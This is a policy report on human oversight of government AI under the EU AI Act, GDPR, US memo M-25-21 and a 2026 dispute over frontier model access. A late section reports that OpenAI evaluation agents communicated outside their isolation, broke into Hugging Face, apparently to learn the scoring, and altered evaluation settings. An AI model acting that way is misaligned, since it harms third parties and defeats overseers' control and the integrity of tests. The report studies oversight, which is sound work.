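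5. The person can find out about the selection, at the latest when the final decision arrives, though a law may allow the agency to withhold details that would help fraudsters.

An official can intervene meaningfully only if they know how the selection rule works and how it affects the final decision. The childcare benefits model would have failed this test because reviewers could not see which indicators had raised a score.

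The regulator also says that an agency may not use a selection rule whose criteria nobody can properly test, and gives the weights in a neural network as an example. It reasons that a claimant who suspected discrimination could not prove it in court. This position is stricter than Article 14, which requires only that overseers be able to interpret the output with the tools available. If courts adopted it, premise 2 of the argument would be weaker for risk selection, because agencies could not lawfully use the most opaque models. For now the position is only advice, and the regulator did not investigate any agency's practice before giving it.

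Drouen's team sent a questionnaire about their practice to 86 public service organisations and held group interviews with eleven. Only 36 organisations completed the questionnaire, so the researchers call their findings indicative. Knowledge of selection tools seemed insufficient overall. Large organisations knew enough, except about discrimination, and some organisations were still working out which tools they used. Many interviewees thought that the selection of a case had no effect on how an official then judged it. Green and Chen's experiments, in which seeing a risk score changed people's decisions, give reason to doubt that.

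### One fraud score under both laws

Suppose a Dutch city buys a machine-learning model that scores welfare applications and flags the riskiest tenth. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the responsibilities would divide roughly like this:

| Who | What they must do | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Design the system so that staff can interpret, override and stop it; document its accuracy, including for particular groups | AI Act, Article 14 and Annex IV |
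| City, before launch | Assess effects on fundamental rights and privacy; confirm that the system is on the EU register | AI Act, Articles 26 and 27; GDPR |
| City, in use | Appoint trained overseers with authority; monitor, keep logs, and suspend use if the system proves dangerous | AI Act, Article 26 |
| Caseworker | Check whether the suspicion holds in this case before anything happens to the applicant | GDPR, Article 22, as the Dutch regulator reads it |
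| City, towards the applicant | Disclose that it uses the model; explain the model's role in the decision | AI Act, Articles 26 and 86; GDPR |

Article 22 may prohibit the arrangement, depending on what happens after the software raises a flag. If the software itself stops a payment, it has made a decision with legal effect. Because that decision rests on profiling, meaning a prediction about a person from personal data, the city would need a specific law to authorise it. Dutch law has a general exception for automated decisions by public bodies, such as awards of child benefit, but it does not cover profiling.

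If a caseworker instead opens the file, sees that a recent change of address raised the score and decides whether to ask for proof, the model has only helped to set priorities, so the city should have no difficulty complying with Article 22.

A caseworker might also send an investigator to the applicant's home after every flag without knowing what caused it. The caseworker orders the visit, but the flag in effect determines who is visited, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens would treat this as an automated decision. The city could check for this by counting how often caseworkers order visits after a flag. If they did so after 980 of 1,000 flags, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the flag was the decision. But as with VioGén, a high rate of agreement would not be conclusive, and the city would also need to know what caseworkers had looked at before agreeing.

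### What applies now

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them. The delay was meant partly to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council of member states followed on 29 June, as HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* reports. They entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the original start date.

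Articles 14, 26 and 27 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act normally applies to systems already in use on those dates only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that launches a fraud score in early 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than three years before these duties apply.

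The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation, which has applied since August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. An agency could use this to resist a request for an explanation, and the applicant would then have to rely on the GDPR.

Technical standards matter because Article 14 gives little detail on how much oversight is enough. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency, has also published guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, but following it does not create the same presumption.

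A standard could test human oversight in very different ways. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. An assessor with a checklist might confirm that a stop button and a training manual exist, and pass a system whose reviewers missed every error. An experiment would reveal those errors if it reproduced real working conditions. The choice matters more because suppliers of benefit systems will assess their own compliance, with no outside inspection before launch.

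### Whether the law expects too much of reviewers

Law students in the Los Angeles trial caught most of their assistant's mistakes, which is some evidence that human oversight can work. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in objecting that there is "no evidence that it actually works". The objection is stronger for risk scores, which reviewers cannot check against a file. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a concern that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they cannot always tell how a model reached its result.

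The provision on automation bias looks especially weak. It only requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, and awareness may change little. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory model despite a warning.

A defender of the Act can reply that it places hardly any duties on the reviewer personally. The supplier must make the system understandable, and the agency must give reviewers training, authority and support. If an agency gave ten people 10,000 decisions a week to approve, the agency would be at fault. The Act also contains requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, so reviewers are not meant to be the only protection against a bad model.

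This reply is more convincing about who should take the blame than about whether errors will get through. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, and Article 26 leaves the agency free to organise its own resources. A supervisory authority could interpret "necessary support" to include enough time, and tests with planted errors would give it figures to judge by. Until an authority or court does so, an agency can claim to comply by appointing a trained official who has the power to override the system but too little time to use it.

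### Loss of control in general-purpose models

The Act makes developers responsible for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are dangers large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

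The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to meet this duty. Every signatory to its safety chapter must assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible sources of loss of control.

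A signatory works out how people might lose control of its model, tests the model for relevant capabilities and tendencies, and compares the result with a level of risk it defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards or withhold the model. It reports its assessment to the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must satisfy the Act in some other way.

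These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Osborne Clarke's text shows. The EU's rules on loss of control over powerful models took effect more than two years before its rules on human oversight of benefits systems.

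Both sets of rules apply when a city builds a benefits assistant on such a model. The model's developer has to consider whether people could lose the ability to direct it or shut it down, while the assistant's provider has to ensure that a caseworker can reject an answer or stop the program. Neither has to examine whether the city would still have staff able to assess a claim without the assistant after ten years. The city's own assessment under Article 27 is the natural place to examine this, but the article does not list dependency among the things the assessment must cover.

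## Human review in United States federal agencies

US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025. A White House memorandum requires them to test and monitor the uses with the greatest effect on people's rights and safety, train the staff who operate them and let affected people appeal. The Department of Homeland Security has exempted dozens of its tools because, in its view, they only support decisions its officers make. An official at the Department of Agriculture has said that agencies no longer have the resources to keep a human in the loop.

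### What M-25-21 requires

In 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually known by its number, M-25-21. The memorandum binds agencies but creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a system cannot invoke it as a European can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR. It does not cover national security systems or software that only follows rules people have written, so a US system like Australia's Robodebt would probably not be covered.

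AI is "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include detecting benefit fraud, scoring the risk posed by foreign nationals, using facial recognition in law enforcement, and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can overrule that official at any time.

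For every high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results expected in real use.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system must review.
3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
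6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

The chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. The power fits awkwardly with the officer's responsibility for promoting AI in the agency.

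Small, short pilot programs are exempt from the required practices if the chief AI officer approves them, but the agency must still apply those practices where practicable. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring all other high-impact uses into compliance, and had to "safely discontinue" any that did not comply.

### What changed from M-24-10

M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that much of the earlier system survived, including chief AI officers, agency governance boards and public inventories. The new memorandum merged the categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one. The federal technology news site FedScoop noted that the new examples no longer included election integrity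 or replacing a person's voice or likeness without consent.

The threshold also changed from the old categories, which covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The memorandum's new test is whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. Brookings paraphrases this as "the principal basis", but under the memorandum's wording an output can qualify even if it is only one of several important reasons. A recommendation that officials usually follow clearly influences the outcome, but an agency can more easily deny that it is a principal basis for the decision.

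### How fast the inventories grew

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105% increase over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports an increase of nearly 70%. The percentages differ because the 2024 totals behind them differ. The first is based on 1,757 uses, and the second is consistent with the total of about 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026).

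Better reporting accounts for some of the growth. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it began to list research projects. Without NASA, the increase from the higher baseline would be about 51%. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known were still pilots or not yet deployed. But the inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and anything introduced through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Generative AI had already spread quickly before 2025. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 32 uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later.

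Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses (12.3%) as high-impact, compared with 16.5% classed as rights- or safety-impacting under the Biden categories the year before. They placed another 110 in a new group, "presumed high-impact but determined not". Brookings matched entries across the two years and found that 175 of the old rights- or safety-impacting uses kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. In more than half of those 32 cases, the agency justified the change by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

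Entries for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The public cannot tell whether a blank means that the safeguard was missing or only that it went unreported. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* points out that even complete entries reveal little, because the descriptions are typically one sentence long.

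### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the 3 April deadline for AI risk management. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reports that the Labor and State departments, Veterans Affairs, NASA, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency were among those that had. Others had reclassified AI uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. The Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department were among the agencies that were behind.

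One of the DHS tools at issue was Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that arrests and deports people, uses it to check identities. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports, based on the department's January inventory, that officers had been using the app since May 2025 but ICE had not finished the impact assessment or monitoring plan. ICE also had no adequate fail-safe and no way for a person to contest a result.

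DHS published an update to its AI inventory in July, three months late. By then it had filled in most of the missing information about high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It had also removed some uses from the requirements. ICE moved a licence-plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to the pilot stage and deleted the entries about its safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS border agency, downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had supplied.

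Some changes went the other way. DHS reclassified a Transportation Security Administration screening tool as high-impact. ICE retired Hurricane Score, which had rated immigrants from one to five on their risk of absconding while their cases were pending. ICE had used the score since February 2019, so its retirement is some evidence against premise 4 of the argument, that reliance on these systems becomes hard to reverse. It is unclear whether the deadline prompted the decision or what replaced the score. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended.

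### Homeland Security's reasons for exempting tools

In January, DHS listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 were presumed high-impact, but DHS determined that they were not. If the department's count is comparable with OMB's, DHS made about two fifths of all such determinations in the government. For most of the 46, DHS reasoned that the tool played a supporting role and was not a principal basis for any decision.

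Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, examines two of these tools, and FedScoop describes a third, which DHS downgraded in July:

| Tool | What it does | DHS's reason |
|---|---|---|
| ELITE, made by Palantir | Extracts information from records such as warrants; ICE reportedly uses it to map possible deportation targets | Its outputs are "limited to normalized address data" |
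| Autonomous Surveillance Tower, made by Anduril | Detects people, vehicles and animals near the border and alerts agents | It "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect |
| Consular Consolidated Database | Helps officers screen visa applications, using facial recognition to detect fraud | It works as an advanced search function |

DHS has a reasonable point about which programs need assessment. Officials use software in almost every decision, and an agency that had to assess every program that reformatted addresses would have less time for the dangerous ones. The memorandum allows for this by stating that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if its output does not actually serve as a principal basis for the decision.

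However, the memorandum states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". DHS therefore has to show how much the output contributes to the decision, even when an officer makes the final choice. ELITE's addresses may be simple data, but if officers rely on them to decide which homes to visit, they could be a principal basis for that decision.

Froude, who works for the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that people cannot review an AI output without being influenced by it. The tower also selects what agents see, because they cannot watch the whole border. An agent can look at the image and dismiss a false alarm, so the tower does not fully determine what happens next. But the agent reviews only what the tower has flagged, so the review cannot catch anything the tower misses.

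DHS classifies Mobile Fortify as high-impact, so Froude overstates the case in writing that the department has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools that way. The department's argument also predates the new memorandum. Under the Biden rules, DHS exempted tools that translate and extract text from emails and mobile phones because a person reviewed the output, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

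Since September 2026, a revised directive has also let the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to the seven practices. But the surveillance ban is the department's own rule, and Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the officer can lift it without independent review, public notice or an expiry date.

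### How a reviewer can remove the safeguards

Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that flags likely fraud, and its software stops payments to everyone flagged. The flag is a principal basis for the decision, so all seven practices in M-25-21 apply. The agency then requires an official to approve each stop, and decides that the official's judgement has replaced the flag as the principal basis. M-25-21 no longer requires the agency to test the model, train the official to interpret it, monitor the results or offer an appeal.

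If the official approves 98 of every 100 flags, the review does little to help a wrongly flagged claimant, who may also have lost the chance to appeal. Other laws may still protect the claimant, but the agency no longer has to collect evidence on whether the official was catching errors, so automation bias could go unnoticed for years.

Monitoring matters because some faults can't be seen in a single case. Lawfare describes an immigration risk score that was based partly on how closely the authorities were already supervising a person. Closer supervision made a high score more likely, and a high score could justify closer supervision. An officer reviewing one file would have seen only a high-risk person under close supervision.

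The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has tried to clarify when human review keeps a tool from counting as high-impact. It wants agencies to use more AI because hiring takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, and it thinks they have been too cautious about the high-impact label. OPM's August 2026 memorandum, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advises that software that screens and summarises job applications is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the record and decides on that basis.

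OPM's test is stricter than the one DHS appears to use. OPM calls it "functional, not formal", meaning an agency must identify what actually justified the decision. The official must consider the whole application, cite evidence in it and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. The agency must also check the tool's accuracy by sampling. If officials in practice approve the output without independent review, the use counts as high-impact.

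These conditions would eliminate much of the time savings the agency hoped for. If 400 people apply for a job and an official spends ten minutes reading each application, the reading takes about 67 hours, with or without an AI summary. The summary can still help by pointing to the relevant passage, as the assistant in the Los Angeles trial did. But if the agency saves most of the 67 hours, its officials have probably stopped doing the review that justified the exemption.

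Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but worried that tools that assess and recommend candidates could be exempt from the minimum practices. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes him as saying that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without counting as high-impact. OPM's guidance is only advisory and applies to hiring, not immigration enforcement.

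Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would close the loophole but also cover many trivial tools. An agency could instead give officials the same sample of cases with and without the AI output and count how often their decisions changed. A fraud flag that changed 30 out of 100 decisions would be hard to describe as a minor aid.

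### The reviewer that agencies cannot afford

The Agriculture Department official was Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead, who spoke at a government technology conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rojas said cutbacks had left the department without the staff or contract support to keep a person in the loop. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said, adding that agencies would have to let the tools do the work "and then report back to us".

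Rojas wanted AI agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role". He would let them run without a person involved only in an agency that had a good framework for managing risk and had analysed its networks. The agency would also need to keep a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world, follow "zero-trust" principles (checking every request, even from programs already inside the network), and continuously monitor its networks and tools. He added that the approach was still developing, that suppliers needed to improve their products, and that the country needed more regulation of AI.

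Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at CBP, supported keeping humans in the loop. He said that AI threatened security measures people had thought extremely safe, and compared using it to giving a gun to a child, where the adult is responsible for the consequences. His argument concerns who should answer for the harm, not how an agency short of staff could review everything. Rojas could accept it and still reject human approval of each action.

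Rojas gave a lack of staff, not confidence in the technology, as the reason for removing the reviewer. He was speaking about IT and security, so his remarks are not evidence that the Agriculture Department has stopped reviewing decisions about farm loans or food benefits.

Brookings counted 318 federal job listings in 2024 that mentioned AI skills, but only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report. Many of the specialists hired in the Biden administration's recruitment drive were still on probation when the 2025 cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss. Nobody has published a count of how many left. Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details, so agencies also need staff who can check contractors' work. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies with few resources may struggle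 to build the safeguards that M-25-21 leaves to them.

Together with the inventories, these figures support premise 1, that governments deploy AI faster than they build the capacity to supervise it. The support is incomplete because job listings don't measure how many people review outputs or how well they do it. Brookings also found that the shortage of skilled staff slows adoption, which narrows the gap somewhat.

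### Limits in place of approvals

Whether Rojas's substitutes are good enough depends on the kind of harm an agency wants to prevent. Limits work well when the action itself is dangerous. An agent that can read a database but not change it cannot delete the records, however badly it malfunctions, and the restriction applies in every case, including those a tired or busy reviewer might miss. For much of an IT security office's work, such limits may protect better than a person who approves hundreds of requests a day.

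Limits on an AI agent's permissions work poorly when the agent is allowed to do something and does it wrongly. Permission to reject loan applications covers unjustified rejections as well as justified ones. ELITE could have very few privileges and still supply an address that sends officers to the wrong home. Network monitoring has the same weakness, since it can detect an unusual transfer of data but a wrongful refusal looks like normal activity. An agency also can't count on its AI agents to "report back" accurately.

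In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) proposes a broader set of limits. Besides restricting when a system may act alone, officials would decide what it may optimise, which data it may use, and what drop in performance would pause it automatically. Santoro argues that reviewing outputs comes too late, because the most important choices are already part of the design. But he concludes that these limits "do not replace oversight" but make it meaningful.

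An agency could let an AI agent complete easily reversed actions alone and require human approval for the rest. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 actions a week, of which 1,900 are easy to reverse, such as sending reminders, and 100 would stop or reclaim a payment. If officials had to approve every action and spent 2.1 minutes on each, they would need 70 hours. If they approved only the 100 payment actions, they could spend 20 minutes on each and need about 33 hours. Checking a random 50 of the other 1,900 for ten minutes each would add about eight hours. In total, officials would spend roughly 40% fewer hours on review, while giving each payment action nearly ten times as much time.

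M-25-21 lets agencies use high-impact AI without a person approving every output. It requires "suitable" oversight, and gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act before anyone could approve it. But an agency that removes the reviewer can no longer claim that a person's judgement is the principal basis for the decision. If the decision significantly affects someone's rights, the memorandum's seven practices for high-impact AI apply, including human review on appeal. The agency would still need people to hear those appeals, set the AI agent's limits and investigate problems found in samples of its decisions, which takes more skill than approving requests.

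## Whether a government can stop a model it does not own

An agency can switch off software it runs itself, but public bodies increasingly depend on general-purpose models that private companies own and run on their own computers. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a third company's systems, and four months later California sued OpenAI over the break-in.

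### The June order and the letter to Anthropic

Official concern about frontier models, the most capable at a given time, grew in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials.

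The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that this rules out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But the order also sets up the kind of testing such a regulator would need.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever that person lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government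 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that weaker models could do everything the report described. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. It added that the Commerce Department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

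On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, starting with US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic added a further safeguard, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

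### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July.

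Accounts differ on how much officials decided. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each partner. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that a White House official denied that the government approves releases. It also cited two people who said that officials were now choosing which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

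OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary (Fortune, 2026) but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" (quoted by the risk analysis firm RANE, 2026). It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have agreed without the letter to Anthropic. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected to stagger the release, though not so severely. But it had also just seen Anthropic lose its best product in one evening.

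### An export power used on a chatbot

The Commerce Department had sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often uses such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China. BIS can send them without warning and without publishing them, so they work quickly.

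The department cited two legal powers. One, in a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners.

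It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, would probably qualify. But a customer who types in a question receives only the model's answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which BIS has treated as a service outside its rules. A bill in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not have it now.

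The department could answer that access allows "distillation", in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export.

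Even if a court accepted the department's reading, the power would have large gaps:

- **American users.** The letter restricted only foreigners. A company able to verify nationality could obey an identical letter and keep serving Americans, however dangerous the model.
- **Training and internal tests.** A company could go on developing the model with staff who are citizens or lawful residents.
- **Published models.** The regulations exempt widely disseminated software, and no letter to a developer can recall copies that other people have already downloaded.
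- **Foreign developers.** Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Withdrawing Fable 5 did nothing about Kimi.

The Treasury's sanctions powers can cover cloud services, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the letter annulled (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, while the case was pending. Courts often decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force, so a short restriction may end before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

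### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of the AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

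OpenAI disclosed that on 19 July five agents had run commands on its research computers and changed the settings of an evaluation, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

In the Dutch and Australian benefit scandals, the software largely did what officials had set it up to do. OpenAI's agents, however, went beyond what the people running them had allowed, so their case fits the fear that people cannot control AI.

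The measures the government had used in June were of little help here. The June order gives officials a chance to examine a model before its release, but this harm came from a company's own test. Export controls govern foreigners' access to technology, and the attack did not depend on such access. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this provision is harder to apply when no person decided to break in.

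Much of what the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI and METR. After several failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that voluntary reports from companies had not been enough. Arnold called for compulsory incident reports, a power to investigate serious cases, and more visibility into how companies use their models internally.

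California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). A lawsuit can expose internal documents and make companies more careful, but it cannot interrupt an attack in progress. Four nonprofits want a court to act earlier and have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze frontier development (Nagle, *Just the Docs*, 2026). They would have to persuade a judge to impose an industry-wide freeze that Congress has not enacted.

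### What a state needs in order to act

A government can stop a dangerous model only if it learns of the danger. In June, the government learned of it because Amazon, one of Anthropic's security partners, raised it with officials. A government that depends on such tips will miss dangers that companies do not notice or prefer not to report.

A government also needs to test claims about a model's safety independently. US officials had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but they and the company had no agreed standard for how serious a weakness must be to justify a recall. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a weakness by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the technique. The companies benefit from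 low ratings, so a government would need its own testers to check them, and some officials doubt that there are enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith".

A government needs legal authority that covers the harm in question. The power to control exports, for example, does not cover a test that goes wrong inside a company. The European Union has given developers of the most capable models duties that extend to loss of control, while the US order relies on developers to volunteer.

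A government also needs another way to do the work, which is easy to neglect because it has nothing to do with the model's safety. Suppose a benefits agency uses an assistant built on one company's model to prepare 10,000 decisions a week, and has ten caseworkers review them. If the model becomes unavailable and each claim takes half an hour by hand, the ten caseworkers can decide 700 claims a week. After 19 days, the length of time Fable 5 was unavailable, about 25,000 claimants would be waiting. To keep up, the agency would need about 143 caseworkers who still knew how to assess a claim.

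The government could stop Fable 5 with tolerable disruption partly because the model was three days old and Anthropic's earlier models stayed online. Once hospitals and benefits offices have used a model for several years, officials might not dare to use the same legal power. The June order makes this more likely because it also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals and utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. An agency could measure its dependency by switching off its AI assistant for a day and counting the unfinished cases. It could then decide how many trained staff to keep, or whether to pay for a second supplier.

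Other governments have even less control, because the US government can cut off a service they use by sending a letter. Anthropic says the Government of Alberta, in Canada, has used its Opus and Sonnet models since 2025 to find security flaws in the government's systems. The June letter did not name those models. If it had, Alberta's Canadian staff would have lost access, and their government would have had no part in the decision.

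### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the summer, both companies have let outsiders examine their work from within. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

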